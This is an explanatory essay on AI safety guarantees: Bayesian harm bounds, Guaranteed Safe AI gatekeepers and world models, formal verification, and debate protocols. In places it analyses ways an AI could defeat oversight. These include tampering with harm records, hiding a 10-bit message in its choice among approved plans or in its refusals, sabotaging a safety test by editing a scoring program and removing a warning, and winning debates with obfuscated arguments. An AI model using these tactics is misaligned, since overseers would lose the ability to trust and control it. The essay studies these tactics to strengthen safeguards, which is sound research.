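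One common way to build an agent on a predictor is to train it to earn rewards while penalizing it for straying from what the predictor alone would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report a problem with this safeguard when the predictor is Bayesian, which is the kind of model the Scientist AI approximates.

If a company trains 100 predictors separately, and each has at most a one in a billion chance of being dangerous by itself, the chance that any of them is dangerous by itself is at most one in ten million. If it instead makes 100 copies of one network, either all of them are dangerous or none are, so the chance stays at most one in a billion. Neither figure includes harm from interactions between the predictors.

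The last gap is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues say they solve only in part. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to show up as wrong answers about harm, so a predictor with such a goal already counts as dangerous under the theorem. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such predictors are rare. Part of the case for their rarity is that people can look for signs of a hidden goal in the Explainer's statements, but there may be none if the network can't express the goal in words.

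### What a builder would still have to show

Even if the predictor matches the posterior exactly, the argument requires the guardrail to be safe over the whole time the system is in use, and checking each answer separately doesn't ensure that. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by almost that much. If the increases add up, the total is about 10, which multiplies the odds by roughly 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%.

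One solution is to set a limit on total risk and divide it among the answers. Keeping the total increase below 0.1 over 1,000 answers would require a threshold of 0.0001 for each. A builder would first have to show how the risks from separate answers combine, which the paper leaves to whoever designs a concrete system.

The builder would also need a working method for sorting facts from claims, a good approximation of the posterior, and evidence that the predictor understands the statements people give it. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the predictor's answers stay consistent when someone paraphrases or translates a question. They also suggest comparing its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody made the claim.

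They also describe two ways to try to disprove their safety argument. In the first, researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, then search for dangerous ones within each band of similar losses. If they found many in one band, R_shell couldn't be as small as claimed. In the second, they would check whether signals the training process can detect, such as the size and direction of its corrections to the network, predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If so, training could be favouring the dangerous ones, and C_bad may be large.

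Passing these tests would prove much less than failing them. Finding no dangerous predictor among 3,000 trained ones would only suggest a rate below about 0.1%, a bound far above one in a billion. Estimating R_shell directly is even harder, because the bands that matter are the low-loss ones, and a random network almost never falls in them. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing physicists' methods for studying rare states, but they accept that experiments alone can't certify a small R_shell.

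The definition of "dangerous" also involves a trade-off. A stricter limit on acceptable risk makes the guarantee more valuable if it holds. But more predictors then count as dangerous, so R_shell is likely to rise and the theorem gives less assurance that training will avoid them.

### The earlier bound on harm

A guardrail that relies on one best estimate can be badly wrong when the evidence fits several theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares these theories to a committee of wise people who disagree, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee follows the majority, it may approve a harmful action. If it uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. But then one eccentric member can block everything, so the paper takes account of how plausible each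 theory is.

Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

Adding up the products gives an average risk of 2.8%. The paper's first method picks the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its prediction of 20%. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the method's estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes, and if C is true, 20% is far too low today.

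The second method also works when observations depend on one another or their source changes. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. With α = 0.05, the method drops C, whose probability is below the required 5%, and the bound is 20%. With α = 0.005, C stays and the bound is 90%.

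This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory)

If A, B and C were equally likely at the start, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1.7%. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail must account for theories with almost no support.

Bengio and colleagues tested both methods in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each with its own average reward, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent initially assigns them equal probability and learns from the rewards it receives. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

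When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were common. Values in between sometimes did slightly better than averaging over the theories and sometimes slightly worse. In this game, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, so settings with a strong guarantee probably block nearly everything.

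Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often blew up when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, because 25 actions with a 10% chance each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't show which is right. After a failure, the data favour the wrong theory, because the record shows no harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

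### Can anyone check that the true theory is included?

Both methods require the system to consider the true theory and give it a prior probability above zero. The game couldn't test this condition, because the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that this condition is circular. To know that the true theory is included, a developer would have to know that the system can model the world correctly wherever harm might occur, and establishing that would already solve most of the safety problem. The critique praises the paper for stating the condition openly and doesn't claim to refute the theorem. It finds a similar pattern in the claim that the predictor has no goals, since no theorem about training can stop people from adding software that gives it goals.

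The critique also says that the guarantee disappears completely if the true theory is missing, which is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that when observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the system settles on whichever theories come closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall can still be wrong about harm. A theory that gives a one-in-a-million disaster a probability of one in a billion fits ordinary data almost as well as one that gets the probability right, and it could easily make up the difference by predicting something common slightly better.

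The best reply comes from the 2026 paper, in which Bengio and colleagues include every theory that a person could write in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and give each one some prior probability. A developer then doesn't have to check that the system has the right theory of chemistry or banking. The developer only has to assume that the world follows rules that some program could describe, a much weaker assumption that many scientists would accept.

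This answers the criticism for an ideal system with unlimited computing power, but it makes the earlier bound almost unusable. Suppose a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. Its prior is then about 10^-301, and α must be below 10^-302. Some of the theories the guardrail must then take into account will almost certainly predict disaster from harmless actions. The earlier paper lists this excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that a human mentor's demonstrations of safe behaviour might help.

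The criticism also applies to the built system, because a real predictor is a neural network that only approximates the posterior. The network may give the true theory no weight even if the exact posterior gives it a positive probability. The critics are therefore right that the theorem can't guarantee its own condition, but developers can still gather evidence about whether it holds. For example, they could train a predictor only on records from before people discovered that asbestos causes cancer, and check whether it gives that possibility a non-negligible probability. Success on many such cases would be a good reason to trust the predictor with similar hazards, but a weaker reason to trust it with hazards unlike anything in the records.

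## Worked case: checking actions against a formal model of the world

The Scientist AI design tries to make the AI system itself trustworthy, whereas Guaranteed Safe AI does not require trusting the system. The system can be an enormous neural network that nobody understands, because it never acts directly. It passes each proposed action to a gatekeeper, together with a proof that the action is acceptable. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

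The *verifier* has to prove that the action meets the *safety specification* according to the *world model*. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes how the system's actions affect everything around it. By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

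They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### A tank that must stay at or below 50 degrees

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical tank, and the specification is that the liquid must never get hotter than 50°C. The world model contains three facts:

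- The thermometer is wrong by at most 1 degree.
- With the heater on, the liquid warms by between 0 and 2 degrees a minute.
- With the heater off, its temperature changes by at most half a degree a minute.

This model sets limits on what could happen but doesn't predict the temperature. Researchers in formal verification call it a *sound over-approximation* if it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes a lot that can't.

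If the thermometer reads 40, the liquid is at 41 degrees or less. Four minutes of heating could take it to 49 at most, so the gatekeeper approves. Five minutes could take it to 51, so the gatekeeper refuses, even if the heater usually adds only one degree a minute and the liquid would have reached only about 45. Using a model that doesn't have to be exact means refusing some harmless actions.

### Does the model include what really happens?

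Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can represent the physical world in symbols accurately enough. Their example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the design of a computer that helped it land, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a faulty transistor could still have ruined. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. The critics add that no drone or self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

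Defenders reply that a guarantee only needs a sound model, like the one for the tank. This is a good answer to the complaint that models are imprecise, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that a model is sound. Suppose someone half empties the tank, so that the heater now adds three degrees a minute. The proof is still correct for a full tank, but the four minutes of heating that the gatekeeper approved could now take the liquid from 41 degrees to 53.

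The designers could widen the model's limits to allow for a rise of four degrees a minute. The model would then cover the half-empty tank, but the gatekeeper could approve only two minutes of heating. A model that allowed any temperature at any time would certainly be sound, but the gatekeeper could never approve anything. The approach therefore needs models that are broad enough to be true but still let the gatekeeper approve useful actions. One critic, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted their paper, thinks it absurd to claim that such models are feasible.

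The two sides have debated this using the example of DNA synthesis. Critics say that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders reply that it's enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets it in, because a virus that can't enter human cells can't infect anyone. The check would also block some useful gene therapies.

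The defenders have the stronger argument if the harm is infection. But the critics also point out that a DNA sequence can do harm without being a virus, for example if someone inserts it into a human cell by gene editing. The proposed check doesn't cover that kind of harm, so it can support the claim that a virus can't infect people, but not the broader claim that a sequence is harmless.

Defenders of the approach also limit its scope. They recommend it for settings with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. They don't recommend it for chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify formally what is safe to say in ordinary language. They also exclude AI systems capable enough to discover and exploit new physics, presumably because such a system could use effects missing from every world model.

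Critics complain that advocates cite the dangers of advanced AI to show that the approach is important, but cite well-understood engineering problems to show that it's feasible. This criticism seems fair. A proof about a power-grid controller is worth having, but it doesn't protect against a different AI system that persuades an operator to switch the gatekeeper off.

### Harms nobody wrote down

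The specification for the tank covers only temperature. Suppose the AI system can also open a valve that drains hot liquid into a river. Draining the tank keeps it below 50 degrees, so the gatekeeper approves the action. The world model might predict the pollution correctly, but no rule forbids it. The designers can add a rule about the river, but the specification may still omit other harms.

Defenders reply that listing the states a particular machine must stay out of is much easier than writing down human values in general. They also argue that a formal specification is public and exact, so outsiders can read it and object, whereas when a company trains a model on written principles, it's hard to tell how a given principle affects the model's behaviour. Finally, they suggest using narrow AI tools to look for surprising plans that the specification allows, such as draining the tank.

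All of this helps people find missing rules, but none of it can establish that the list is complete. In some settings, designers can avoid the problem by listing what is allowed instead. The gatekeeper for the tank could accept only "heater on" and "heater off". For DNA synthesis, one of the paper's authors proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences and that the machines refuse everything else. If such a list omits something useful, people will notice and complain, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden things lets something harmful through. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, and a list of allowed actions is impractical when the system's job is to invent new ones.

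### How far ahead the verifier can see

A cautious model's predictions become less informative the further ahead they extend. Suppose the thermometer reads 40 and the heater is off. The liquid is at 41 degrees or less and could warm by half a degree a minute, so after 18 minutes it could be at 50. Beyond that, the verifier can't rule out overheating even if the AI system does nothing, so no proof can cover a whole day without new readings.

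Defenders think proofs that cover only a short time are enough if something simple can always take over. In a *black-box simplex architecture*, an advanced AI controller runs the machine while a much simpler backup controller stands by. Before each step, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the machine afterwards, not that the advanced controller is safe for ever.

Suppose the tank's backup is a slow mechanical switch that turns off the heater and starts a cooling pump. The switch takes a minute to work, and the heater may stay on until then, warming the liquid by up to 2 degrees. The backup can therefore keep the liquid from going above 50 if it is triggered at 48 or below. This means the gatekeeper can allow another minute of heating whenever the thermometer reads 45 or less. The liquid is then at 46 at most, and the extra minute brings it to 48 at most, which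 is still low enough for the backup to work. The verifier never checks more than two minutes ahead, but the tank stays safe as long as the world model is right and the backup works.

### What an approved answer can carry

An action can meet the specification and still do something else. Suppose 1,024 heating plans would all pass the check. By choosing one of them, the AI system could send a 10-bit message (2^10 = 1,024) to anyone who knows the code. The gatekeeper would approve whichever plan the system chose, because each is harmless by itself.

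Defenders would require a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. For the tank, the specification could ask for the cheapest safe plan and include a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over 1,000 questions, though, it could convey up to 1,000 bits through its choices of when to decline, so the designers would also need to limit refusals. If requiring a single correct answer is impractical, they can instead limit the number of acceptable answers.

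### When the machine stops matching the model

Guaranteed Safe AI would usually include a monitor that hands control to the backup when something happens that the world model doesn't allow. This makes it less risky to use models that nobody has proved sound. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation that modeled the soft rubber on the bat as three springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has certified a limit on its errors. A monitor could detect when the real ball strayed too far from the simulation's predictions.

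The guarantee depends on a model of the world, and the monitor is there to detect when that model stops being accurate. One critic asks why anyone would need a monitor if they really had a guarantee, which is reasonable as a complaint about the name "Guaranteed Safe AI".

Comparing the readings with the model may not reveal the error soon enough. In the half-empty tank, the heater adds three degrees a minute. Suppose the thermometer is exactly right and heating starts at 42 degrees. After one minute the reading is 45, so the gatekeeper allows another minute of heating, and after two minutes it is 48. The model allows a rise of 4 degrees in two minutes, plus up to 2 degrees of thermometer error, so a rise of 6 raises no alarm. The gatekeeper refuses more heating because the reading is above 45, and the backup takes over. But the switch needs a minute to turn the heater off, and by then the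 liquid has reached 51.

If heating had started at 40 degrees, the backup would have taken over at 46 and the liquid would have peaked at 49. The safety margin would have been enough, but only by luck. A liquid-level sensor would fix this particular problem, but a better backup might not, because its proof relies on the same world model. If the designers were wrong about how fast the liquid heats, they may also be wrong about how fast it cools.

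### Where the bugs were in verified software

Software is the best place to see how these failures turn out in practice, because programmers have been proving things about programs for decades. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had proofs that a computer had checked. The researchers found 16 bugs:

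| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | A server that receives the same update twice applies it twice and can overwrite newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system can lead the tool to pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checks the wrong variable, so it always passes |
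| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The rows correspond roughly to the parts of Guaranteed Safe AI. The connecting code corresponds to the world model because it relies on the programmers' assumptions about how the real network and disk behave, and it had most of the bugs. In one case the programmers assumed that a server would never crash halfway through saving its data. The server deleted the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost both. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which is what keeping several copies of the data is supposed to prevent.

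The proofs worked very well for what they covered. In a study lasting more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none, whereas mature programs without proofs have many. The program with the fewest unverified parts had no bugs in its connecting code.

They also showed that a specification can require too little. By changing seven lines of one program, they switched off the part that stops it from carrying out a repeated request twice. The program still passed verification because the specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and had never meant to guarantee this property, but people who build applications on such a program generally expect it. Deliberately breaking a program is an easy way to test a specification. A similar test would work for a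 gatekeeper, because if it approves a plan that everyone agrees is dangerous, its specification is missing a rule.

Three research prototypes are a small sample. The researchers also focused on the programs and their specifications, so they may have missed faults in operating systems or hardware.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Proofs like these took experts a great deal of time in 2017, but they now take much less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that the tests would pass on every input up to a set size.

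EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof that, for each of 239 tests, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all. The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

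The project has the same three parts as Guaranteed Safe AI. The fuzz tests supply the specification, a formal description of a processor and of Linux is the world model, and a proof checker called Rocq does the verifying. The proofs leave out quite a lot:

- **Wrong answers.** A program can exit normally and still return the wrong result, unless one of its internal checks happens to catch it.
- **Other ways into the library.** The proofs cover only the code that the 239 tests run.
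- **Other conditions.** The model has one thread, a fixed amount of memory and no dynamic linking (loading shared code while the program runs). It also assumes that the hardware works.
- **Other processors.** The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V chips. The same library compiled for an ordinary PC is a different set of instructions.
- **Unpatched copies.** Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers only the fixed version.

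Some of these gaps may close quickly. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, but far more deployed software runs on it.

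In the same Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. If the description is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the interpreter behaves like Python. So the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This is a very good way to test a world model, but it requires a system that people can run that many times, which nobody can do with a power grid or a human body.

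Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI used to say that it was mostly vapourware and that AI wouldn't help with the proofs soon enough. Those objections no longer hold for software, but the critics' doubts about world models and specifications still do, and people in the field now describe these as the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions.

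### How the UK's programme changed

The best-known programme based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funding agency. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, was its first director. The programme originally had three strands: tools for writing models and proofs, specialised AI systems that would use the tools, and applications in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped that successful applications would build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

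In November 2025, it abruptly cancelled a competition for teams to develop the specialised AI systems, just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have picked no winner anyway, because he expected ordinary frontier models to have most of the necessary abilities soon. The new plan appeared in May 2026, under a new director, Nora Ammann. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme made these changes:

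| Change | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the strand on specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million to the tools | General AI models are improving faster than expected | AI progress |
| Added applications that involve only software, starting with cybersecurity | AI is making cyberattacks easier, and software projects give results sooner | AI progress |
| Put society's resilience ahead of agreement on gatekeepers | Timely international agreement has become less likely | Politics |

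The reasons given for the move into cybersecurity are urgency, speed and an earlier success. In a US military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. None of these reasons came from failure analysis, and neither document reports that researchers had found a flaw in the design or given up on modelling physical systems. The stated reasons therefore don't support reading the move as a concession to the critics, even though software is where world models work best.

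Someone analyzing the original plan's failure modes in 2024 could still have anticipated the political problem. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so the plan depended on governments or companies requiring gatekeepers everywhere. An analyst could have treated this like any other condition and asked what would be left of the plan if it weren't met. Much of the plan would have remained, because secure software is useful even without an agreement to require gatekeepers.

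Reasoning about failures shapes some of what the programme now funds. Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, most of what people still have to take on trust will be in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people check these by showing counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also looking for ways to show a regulator that a proof applies to the system actually in use.

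## Worked case: training for honesty by debate

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a specification that a computer can check, whereas debate is for questions a person has to judge, such as whether a research paper's conclusions follow from its data. If people can't properly evaluate an AI system's work, training it on their approval rewards answers that merely look right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about the answer in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner.

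The judge can settle a debate without following the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which calls a software library. Soon they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, and the judge can look that up. Honesty should win because a false conclusion needs a false step, and the opponent earns its reward by leading the judge to it.

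The 2018 paper included a theorem that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge who can check only small steps can still get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The theorem's main condition is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false step.

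### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported what happened when people debated physics questions under these rules. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims. Dishonest debaters could also say something ambiguous and decide later what it meant. For AI debaters, the researchers proposed saving a copy of the system each time it makes a statement. The opponent can then ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

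They had no fix for the next problem, the *obfuscated argument*. This is a false argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake with any feasible amount of effort.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no ordinary computer can find its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. If the honest debater picks one at random, it has a 10% chance of picking the false one. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten, and the process repeats. After three rounds, the honest debater has a one in 1,000 chance of having picked the range that contains the factor every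 time.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing for them. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments without this weakness for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if its answer is wrong. It doesn't know which claims are false, so it can't reveal them under questioning.

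Long correct arguments and long false ones can look much the same to a judge. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps, and a false one has 999 correct steps and one mistake. A judge who checks 50 random steps of the false argument has only a 5% chance of finding the mistake. The opponent of the correct argument can also say that it probably contains a mistake, just as an honest opponent would say about the false one.

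The 2018 theorem is still true, but its guarantee does not cover real debaters, because their computing power is limited. Unlike many of Christiano's failure stories, this one came from people playing the debate game, so it was hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

### The first repair

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a fix called doubly-efficient debate. The debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so the honest side can check it with a reasonable amount of work. In the software example, the first system would have to document its code so thoroughly that it answered every plausible criticism in advance.

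This gives up most of what made debate attractive. According to the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The next repair therefore had to let debaters skip most of the argument again.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. One AI system, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each claim is to be true:

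1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover bets that the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original question, which settles the bet.
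4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the question.
5. In the last round, a person's judgement settles the bet.

An estimator that lies at the start must eventually contradict itself or the judge. Because the stakes rise each round, the prover then wins more than it lost earlier.

In the prime-number example, the estimator's output is that the number isn't prime and that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim therefore has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of the claims, and the judge can determine whether that claim is true. The prover gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so the average gain is zero. Betting the other way also averages zero, so the prover can't profit from hiding a mistake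 that it can't find itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol. Let *d* be the number of times the prover breaks a question down, and let ρ measure how sensitive its arguments are to small errors.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover is rewarded. If it can answer all its own subclaims and its arguments are no more sensitive than ρ allows, it receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.

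*Soundness* means that lying costs the prover something. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to:

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

Here η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that lies on one question in five earns at most 0.0031 plus η, so η has to be well below 0.0008 for the difference to show.

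The compute the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice the prover would have to split questions into two or three subclaims at a time. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good enough estimator exists but not that training will find one.

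### When the argument is too delicate

The number ρ comes from the *stability condition*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong.

Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and 66 out of 99 did. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies had found that it works, one mistake would change the answer, and ρ would be 50. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct has a ρ of 100.

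Suppose the prover offers a correct 100-step proof. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false and give each step a 99% chance of being correct. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimator is off by only one percentage point, so the prover earns very little. The estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument with one mistake in 100 steps, so the protocol can't distinguish the two and rejects both.

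The proof of soundness doesn't rely on stability, so when stability fails, the protocol may reject a true answer but still doesn't reward a false one. Developers can also tell that something is wrong, because the prover's average reward falls below a known level.

This is a real improvement, but it avoids the 2020 problem more than it solves it. Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish long, delicate, correct arguments from false ones, and the new protocol excludes both. If most useful questions turn out to need delicate arguments, developers will have a strong reason to use something less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to computer-checked proofs and debating only claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. That is much more practical now that AI systems can write such proofs.

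An earlier preprint also defined the stability condition in terms of the wrong probabilities, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who weren't among the original authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. Until then, anyone relying on the theorem faced the risk Ord and colleagues describe, that the argument behind a guarantee is wrong.

### A safety case built on debate

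Even a perfect protocol would leave a lot to prove about the trained system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025 by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a full argument would need. It considers an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage the work by producing false results. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre.

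The argument has four claims:

| Claim | Main condition | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has made the system good at debate | The models explore all the strategies that would earn high rewards | A model avoids certain arguments so that training can't reinforce them |
| 2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest | No obfuscated arguments, and good human input | Judges share a bias, or a word changes meaning between subclaims |
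| 3. It doesn't become much less honest in use | Developers keep training it by debate while it works | Updates come too rarely to stop it drifting |
| 4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Low stakes, so that harm takes many bad actions | A few well-chosen errors are enough |

"Honest" here means giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. They call the missing evidence about exploration a major gap, and expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts.

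The fourth claim is easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose the system gives wrong answers or takes bad actions 0.1% of the time and produces 10,000 outputs in one run, so that ten are bad. Ten random errors in a research project would probably do little damage. But the sketch assumes that the system chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible, so the claim has to be judged by what ten deliberately chosen errors could do.

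Two bad actions could be enough to sabotage a safety test. One could change the scoring program so that it skips failures, and the other could remove the warning that would have revealed the change. If sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, an error rate that allows ten is reassuring, but if it takes two, that rate is far too high. A builder therefore has to estimate the smallest number of bad actions that sabotage would take, because no debate theorem supplies it.

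The 0.1% limit on errors also has to hold within each run, not just on average across runs. Over 100 runs, a 0.1% average allows 1,000 errors, and a system could make all of them in a single run.

As a further protection, Buhl and colleagues would train a checker to debate the finished paper several times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. But if the judges share a bias, a false paper that exploits it could pass every debate.

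### Progress on better protocols

Buhl and colleagues list five areas for research: better debate protocols, experiments, exploration, high-stakes uses, and how far honesty leads to safe behaviour in general. They hoped, among other things, that better protocols would not need the stability condition.

That now looks unlikely without a new kind of theory. Li, Xun and colleagues prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that if the argument's sensitivity is ρ at each of *d* levels, a checker needs on the order of ρ^*d* human judgements to find a false subclaim reliably. The result applies to every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. All earlier theory on debate treated it this way. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

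Li and colleagues also give a simpler protocol that comes close to this limit. The prover lists its subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks one subclaim at random to debate next, with odds that depend on how much each one matters. Suppose the prover lies about the drug and says that 66 of the 99 studies support it. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time.

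A three-level debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lying prover. An honest prover never loses, so a single loss shows that the prover lied, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a lying prover at least once. Checking every branch would take almost a million judgements if each claim split into 99 subclaims. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

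The calculation assumes that human judgements are always right. If 1% of them are wrong, an honest prover would wrongly lose about two of those 190 debates. A liar that the opponent catches at the minimum rate would lose about five. Telling the two apart reliably would take many more debates, and even those might not help if the human errors all went in one direction.

In other theoretical work, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the usual framework, in which the AI system's advantage is that it can solve extremely hard computational problems. Even a superhuman system probably can't solve the worst cases of those problems, so the paper argues that the theory should be about learning instead.

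### Experiments with training and judges

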